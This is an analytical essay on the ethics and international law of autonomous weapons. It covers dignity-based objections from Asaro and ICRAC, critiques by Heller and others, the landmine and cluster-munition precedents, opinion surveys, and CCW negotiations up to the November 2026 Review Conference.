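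Autonomous weapons may sometimes kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers would kill twelve civilians in an operation and machines would kill ten. Anyone who insists on soldiers so that humans make the decisions accepts two more deaths, and those two people had dignity as well. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks what moral argument against the machines could remain in such a case. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it obeys humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He concedes that autonomous weapons may never meet this standard in close fighting in dense cities.

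Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison because they think only humans can grasp the meaning of killing. They also doubt that machines will outperform humans. Heller cited a figure of nearly 95% to support his optimism about machines telling real guns from fake ones. Schwarz and Renic traced it to a company's promotional video for a device that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. This is a fair criticism of his evidence, but better machines would remove the doubt, which has nothing to do with dignity.

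### Target profiles and killing approved in advance

A weapon that finds and attacks people by itself needs a target profile, such as a heat signature or the outline of a rifle. In a 2025 statement, ICRAC objects that this makes destroying a person the machine's goal, when the proper aim in war is to remove a threat. It considers this morally different from attacking a tank with people inside. Human Rights Watch likewise objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

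Describing people by their visible features does not in itself degrade them, since the laws of war also rely on such features. As Heller points out, soldiers in uniform are lawful targets even if they have no intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender must show it, for instance by raising his hands. An army that teaches recruits to recognise enemy uniforms gives them something very like a target profile.

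ICRAC's objection that designers "pre-authorize" the killing is a better argument. The law permits a soldier to shoot an enemy in uniform but does not require him to. Saxon gives several examples of people who used less force than they could have. In 1871, when angry civilians demonstrated outside besieged Paris, Prussian commanders told their subordinates to shoot as a last resort. One officer preferred to hit people with the flat of his sabre. A target profile turns permission into an instruction, because once the weapon finds a match, nobody can decide that this death is unnecessary.

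Heller thinks such mercy does more harm than good. He argues that sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences that are more likely to make war less humane, and that compassion introduces biases. An enemy whom a soldier spares today may indeed kill somebody tomorrow. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, instead criticises dignity arguments as appeals to moral rights for combatants that humanitarian law does not contain. Asaro could accept that description, since he is asking for new law. To answer Heller, he would have to say that the freedom to spare an enemy is worth having even if people sometimes die as a result.

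Armies also authorise killing in advance when they plan an ambush or lay a minefield. Soldiers in an ambush can still hold their fire, but a mine can't, so ICRAC's objection applies to mines as well. The objection becomes stronger as more time passes between approval and attack. An officer watching a road who approves a profile one minute before the strike is giving something close to an ordinary order to fire. If a programmer loaded the same profile six months earlier, nobody has considered the people on the road today.

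An autonomous weapon need not be designed to kill. Lin suggested that a robot might wound combatants instead, since it does not have to protect its own life. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* (2024) raises the possibility that precise weapons could spare people the slow, degrading deaths that cruder ones have caused. Both suggestions could reduce suffering, but neither answers the objection about advance approval, which applies equally to a painless death.

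### The worth of everyone

In 2014 Asaro asked whether we diminish the value of human life by handing decisions about it to machines. He said that slavery and torture are evil partly because they lower the worth of human beings in general, and that "we may decide" killing by machine does the same. By 2025 this suggestion had become an assertion in the ICRAC statement, which says that all of humanity suffers when somebody violates human dignity. The statement also adds dropping bombs on children to the examples of slavery and torture.

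Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic of the dignity argument, holds that only individuals have dignity and that talk of the species' dignity inflates the word. Amanda Sharkey reports the reply that each decision to let a machine kill could violate the dignity of the individual it kills. This may rescue the claim about consideration, but it means abandoning the claim that everyone loses dignity.

The comparison with slavery has a similar weakness. Slavery wrongs the enslaved person, and if it also lowers everyone else's worth, it does so because of that wrong. Killing by machine could lower everyone's worth in the same way only if it first wronged the person killed, and the critics dispute that it does. The example of bombs dropped on children does not support the argument, because it is usually humans who decide to drop them.

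The statement also includes a prediction that if we accept such killing on the battlefield, we will find it more acceptable elsewhere. Public acceptance of armed police robots would be an obvious test. The fear is reasonable and does not depend on the species having a dignity of its own, but the statement includes no evidence for the prediction.

Some critics add that the modern idea of dignity is recent. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) cites Remy Debes, a historian of the concept, who notes that the word is absent from Magna Carta and has no moral sense in the English Bill of Rights of 1689. This history shows that dignity is not a timeless standard that everyone shares, but it is little evidence that the idea is wrong, since the conviction that slavery violates dignity is also fairly recent.

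### The effect on those who kill

Asaro's argument from virtue concerns the people who use the weapon rather than its targets. In 2014 he warned that removing human control over targeting would also take moral responsibility away from operators, who could then no longer exercise their moral character or the virtues of a warrior. If automation spread to strategy and politics, commanders and leaders would lose their part in directing events too. He cited no studies of operators. The claim is partly true by definition, since nobody can show good judgment in a decision they don't make, but showing that operators' character suffers as a result would require evidence.

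Saxon rejects most of what Asaro says about the dead, but his view is close to Asaro's on this point. He argues that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the living, because people develop judgment by reflecting on experience and the speed of such warfare will leave them no time to reflect. He supports this with philosophy and history rather than observations of crews who use such weapons.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz go further, arguing that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets. They say two other processes make this worse: authorisation, which lets people feel that a higher authority has already settled the moral question, and routine, which turns killing into a series of small tasks. They draw on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three processes and so wear away moral restraint.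 We can learn from that history how ordinary people came to take part in massacres, but not how much a particular targeting system changes the people who use it. The analogy is weakest where a machine takes over the killing so completely that no operator performs it as a routine.

In their 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic give a more concrete example from Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to suggest targets. They quote a description of personnel who could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a rapid series of "Accept" decisions. The figure shows how routine the work can become, but not how it affects the people doing it. Because Maven keeps a human in the decision, the figure is evidence against a nominal human check at least as much as against full autonomy. Researchers could test the fear about character by comparing how often crews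 refuse or abort attacks when they choose the targets themselves and when software suggests them.

### Whether to put dignity first

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) wanted campaigners to lead with the argument from dignity. They saw two problems with the usual argument that machines can't tell civilians from combatants. Engineers can respond by trying to build machines that can, and the argument doesn't protect combatants, whom the law allows armies to kill. An argument from dignity covers soldiers too and still applies when sensors improve.

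Amanda Sharkey also supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but she would not rest the case on dignity because other weapons violate it too and the word is ambiguous. It can mean a worth that nobody can lose or a standing that humiliation can destroy, and some writers treat it as a right while others treat it as the basis of all rights. She grants that appealing to dignity is useful in campaigning because it provokes a strong reaction. She cites the president of KAIST, a South Korean university, who responded to a threatened boycott by promising that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. She points out that nobody could tell what else the promise ruled out.

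She prefers to combine several arguments, and is most convinced by the argument that machines lack the understanding to apply the laws of war. Rosert and Sauer consider this kind of argument vulnerable to technical progress, and since 2019 language models have become much better at applying vague legal standards, though not yet from sensor data in battle. The dignity argument is more durable, but it may not lead to a complete ban. Perišić (2025) found that opponents of such a ban do not necessarily think the weapons respect dignity. They may consider other solutions more appropriate, and Perišić asks whether a requirement of meaningful human control could bring the two sides together.

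## The treaty he asked for and his statements at the United Nations

In 2012 Asaro left the detailed definitions in his treaty to negotiators, but he insisted that its central requirement be "an informed and considered human decision" in every use of force.

Because the rule concerns the decision, a software update that lets a missile choose its own targets could make a legal missile illegal. Asaro saw a similar consequence in existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful. He argued that adding automatic targeting to an approved weapon creates a new method, which needs its own review.

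A ban of this kind doesn't depend on a list of weapons, so it is hard to evade with a new design. It is also hard to police. Inspectors can count missiles and dig up mines, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a pilot or a program picks the target. Asaro therefore seems optimistic in writing that such a ban should be no harder to implement than other arms-control treaties.

### Anderson and Waxman's objections

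Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, had argued against a ban in "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers", a policy essay from the same year. They agreed that the world needed norms for these weapons and wanted the United States to shape them early. But they assumed that the weapons would certainly arrive, that they would come gradually, and that some would be precise enough to spare civilians. They therefore concluded that a prohibition would be "unworkable as well as ethically questionable".

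As a historian of technology, Asaro disputed the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. He argued that inventions look inevitable afterwards only because we know they happened. Many attempts to sell the light bulb failed before one succeeded, and its spread depended on electric utilities and on other appliances, such as toasters. Armies may also decline to adopt what engineers can build. He feared that if people were told autonomous weapons were coming anyway, few would debate whether accepting them was moral.

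He also wrote that the weapons "do not exist and are not being used", though he granted that simple systems could already have their essential elements. That claim is now out of date. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Anderson and Waxman were right about where the technology was heading, and a treaty can no longer come before the weapons, as Asaro had hoped it would. But he had also said that states could ban them after their first use, and they still can. Asaro (2025) was still telling diplomats, on ICRAC's behalf, that autonomous weapons were far from technically inevitable.

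Asaro took Anderson and Waxman's point about gradual development to mean that people could accept the end result because each small step would look acceptable. He called this an inversion of the slippery-slope argument, since a series of steps that are "not too awful" can still end somewhere terrible. He would prevent that by requiring a human to be meaningfully involved in every decision to use lethal force.

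However, that line is difficult to maintain when changes are gradual. Suppose an army gives its officers ten minutes to consider each target, then five, then one. The army has introduced no new weapon, and no single reduction obviously breaks the rule. Negotiators would have to agree on a minimum time or some other measurable standard, because the word "meaningfully" does not set one.

Asaro divided the objection that a ban is unworkable into doubts about implementing it and doubts about political support. As evidence of support, he cited the many officers, policymakers, engineers and defence executives he had met who would favour a ban. Most countries have since supported work towards a treaty, so he was right that the idea would be popular, but he was too optimistic about the governments best able to build the weapons. He answered the ethical objection to a ban as he had answered Arkin,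 by arguing that the machine should advise the soldier.

### Bans that not everyone obeys

Asaro did not expect full compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. He cited the international bans on landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area. He wrote that these bans had not eliminated the weapons but had made them harder to manufacture profitably and to use without repercussions.

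The claim about manufacturers has some support. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, but Textron, the last American company making these weapons, announced in 2016 that it would stop. It cited weak orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales.

The war in Ukraine has weakened both treaties. Russia belongs to neither and has used both kinds of weapon there on a large scale. The United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Citing the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, with withdrawals taking effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

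The bans still achieved something. The five governments had to defend their decision in public and give six months' notice, and most members stayed. But a ban is evidently weakest where a member borders a heavily armed country that never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in that position from the start. They might also find these weapons harder to give up than mines, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and armies therefore have a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack alone.

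### Public opinion and public conscience

In 2012 Asaro also cited the public's moral apprehension about these weapons, which he described as strong and widespread. This apprehension could matter legally under the Martens Clause, which refers to public conscience. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed autonomous weapons.

Asaro and the political scientist Michael Horowitz disagreed in April 2015 about how much opinion surveys can show. Horowitz complained that earlier survey questions about the weapons had lacked context. In two survey experiments, published in 2016, he varied what American respondents read before they answered. They were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

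The Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian research group, published an international poll in November 2015. It offered the questionnaire online in 14 languages and received answers from 1,002 people in 54 countries. Of the respondents, 67% wanted an international ban on all autonomous weapons, and 85% opposed using them for attack. The poll is poor evidence of world opinion because respondents chose to take part and averaged fewer than 20 per country. Horowitz's method was better for finding out what changes people's minds, but he applied it only to Americans.

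The two sets of results are compatible. Someone may want their country to match a rival's autonomous weapons and still prefer a treaty under which neither has any. Horowitz's findings are therefore evidence against the idea that people reject the weapons unconditionally, but not necessarily against public support for a ban.

In his 2016 book chapter "Jus nascendi, robotic weapons and the Martens Clause", Asaro distinguished public conscience from public opinion, because conscience involves moral reflection and a quick answer to a questionnaire may not. He would look for public conscience in public discussion, scholarship, art, individual reflection and collective action, through which a society works out its moral views.

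The distinction between opinion and conscience is reasonable. A frightened majority might approve of torture, and few people would call that a dictate of conscience. But the distinction also means that campaigners can't dismiss Horowitz's numbers as mere opinion and then present the 67% as conscience. Scholarship and public debate also include defenders of autonomous weapons, such as Arkin, so somebody still has to decide whose reflection counts. Asaro's approach offers no procedure for that as clear as counting survey answers.

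### Statements in Geneva and New York

Asaro spoke in the ethics session of the first CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, and supporters of new rules have usually wanted to add a sixth. In 2025 ICRAC said that ethics had not been the main subject of substantive discussion at the CCW for many years.

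In August 2019 Asaro, then ICRAC's vice-chair, responded to a draft from the chair of the CCW's expert group that aimed at a "normative framework". He urged the chair to aim for a legally binding instrument instead of a framework whose legal status was unknown or unstated. He objected to treating the group's "guiding principles" as an outcome, because they were meant to guide the discussion. He also complained that the draft did not mention human control, although many states had called it central.

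The CCW's members did not adopt the goal he wanted. That November they endorsed eleven guiding principles and told the group to continue working on a "normative and operational framework". Later drafts dealt better with human control. A version that ICRAC welcomed in May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a human to assess the legal and ethical aspects of an attack. However, the term "context-appropriate" still leaves states plenty of room to decide how much control a situation needs.

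In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, where Asaro delivered two ICRAC statements on 13 May 2025. One was about ethics, including proportionality and human dignity. The other was about technical risk and gave several reasons for caution that do not depend on the dignity argument.

The technical statement is mainly about testing. ICRAC argued that the tools for verifying and validating AI systems in weapons do not yet exist and may not be possible. Suitable data are hard to collect in a war zone, and a system trained on past events may predict badly when the situation changes. Developers therefore have to update it often and retest it after each substantial update, which may break something that worked before. ICRAC added that generative AI produces false results that look accurate, and that developers can manage these errors but never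 eliminate them.

Unavoidable errors do not by themselves rule out a weapon, since soldiers make errors too. The comparison depends on how often each errs and how bad the results are, and the statement has no figures on either. The problem with updates is more serious for governments that want to regulate the weapons rather than ban them. A legal review could be out of date within weeks, and reviewers would have to decide which updates are large enough to require another.

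ICRAC also returned to Asaro's 2012 worry about unintended escalation. It added that a sensor or computer error could look like an attack, and that leaders who overestimate what their systems can do might strike first. Better target recognition would not remove this danger, because a weapon can hit the right military target when no government wanted to start fighting.

### The soldier and the tank

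Asaro made a large concession in the ethics statement. In 2012 he had required a human decision for each killing. In 2025, speaking for ICRAC, he followed the two-tier approach of the ICRC, which since 2021 has recommended banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Under this approach, a regulated weapon could autonomously attack objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, as long as humans can safely supervise it.

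Under the treaty Asaro asked for, an autonomous weapon could not target people or civilian objects, even objects that an army may lawfully attack because the enemy is using them for military purposes. An army could let a machine hunt for tanks, but not for a civilian truck carrying shells to the front.

In the statement, ICRAC acknowledges that, legally, soldiers on foot might count as military objects by nature and can pose a threat just as a tank does. ICRAC treats them differently because it objects to making a person's death the machine's goal. Someone who attacks a tank aims to destroy the vehicle and only accepts that the people inside may be killed.

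This resembles the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy that can permit causing a death one foresees but does not intend. If the crew jumps out before the missile hits, the attack still succeeds because the tank is destroyed, whereas a weapon aimed at a soldier misses its target if the soldier gets away.

The reason therefore shows that the crew are not the target, but not that anyone has considered their lives, which Asaro's 2012 principle required. That principle made no exception for deaths that are side effects. Civilian deaths near a military target are also side effects, and Asaro insists that a moral agent must weigh those lives.

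Suppose a drone searches a valley, recognises a tank by its shape and destroys it with three soldiers inside. The statement would allow this attack, but it also describes any life lost to an algorithm's decision as taken arbitrarily. Either the three deaths were arbitrary, and ICRAC should oppose the attack, or the sentence about arbitrary killing is too broad.

Asaro might answer that a supervisor must consider each tank before the drone fires. A human would then decide about the crew, but the drone would no longer be autonomous by his definition, so the concession would allow nothing new. He might instead treat the commander's order to attack tanks in that valley as the decision about their crews. But another commander could say the same about an order to attack infantry there. Asaro's objection to anti-personnel weapons would then have to rest entirely on the difference between aiming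 at people and aiming at things.

Letting a machine target tanks raises some of the same problems as letting it target people. Software that checks only a vehicle's shape will miss a crew waving a white cloth from the hatch. If the tank is parked beside a school, someone has to judge proportionality, which ICRAC says a machine cannot do. The permission could therefore safely cover only places without civilians. Even there, the dangers in the technical statement remain, because a mistaken strike on a tank column could start a war as easily as one on infantry.

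The concession makes more sense as diplomacy. A rule against targeting people is easier to write than a rule about meaningful control, and it leaves room for defences that shoot down missiles. The Ottawa Treaty offers a precedent, since it does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although these kill people too. It protects tank crews less than people on foot, and ICRAC now accepts a similar difference.

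### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had hoped the CCW's Seventh Review Conference would launch negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026, his last year in office. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

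In September the CCW's expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described as heavily watered down. He wrote that Russia and the United States had again weakened the text. Before the conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. By Friday evening the talks were going into overtime and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, as The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

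Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer. His account is valuable because he recorded how the proposed mandate changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported finishing within a year.
- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and the new rules were mainly to clarify or codify existing law.
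- On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
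- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The members agreed to draw up this instrument by 2028. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. ABC News described Russia as the main obstacle and said the United States also wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names Israel as another opponent.

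Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be viewed more pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Elke Schwarz, an ICRAC member and the critic of Heller's views, called it a "damp squib outcome" and questioned whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

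Asaro objected to a framework that did not state its legal status. Seven years later, the CCW had agreed to work on an instrument, but had not settled whether it would be legally binding. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if neither Russia nor the United States objects at a later meeting.

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties negotiated them elsewhere after the CCW failed to ban either weapon. A willing majority of states could do the same for autonomous weapons, but a treaty without the main military powers would face the problem that led five countries to leave the Ottawa Treaty.

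It could also choose a narrower ban. On 3 December 2026 the Red Cross's law and policy blog published ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban would cover the part of ICRAC's 2025 position on targeting people. States would still need other rules for civilian objects with military uses, and for tanks with people inside.
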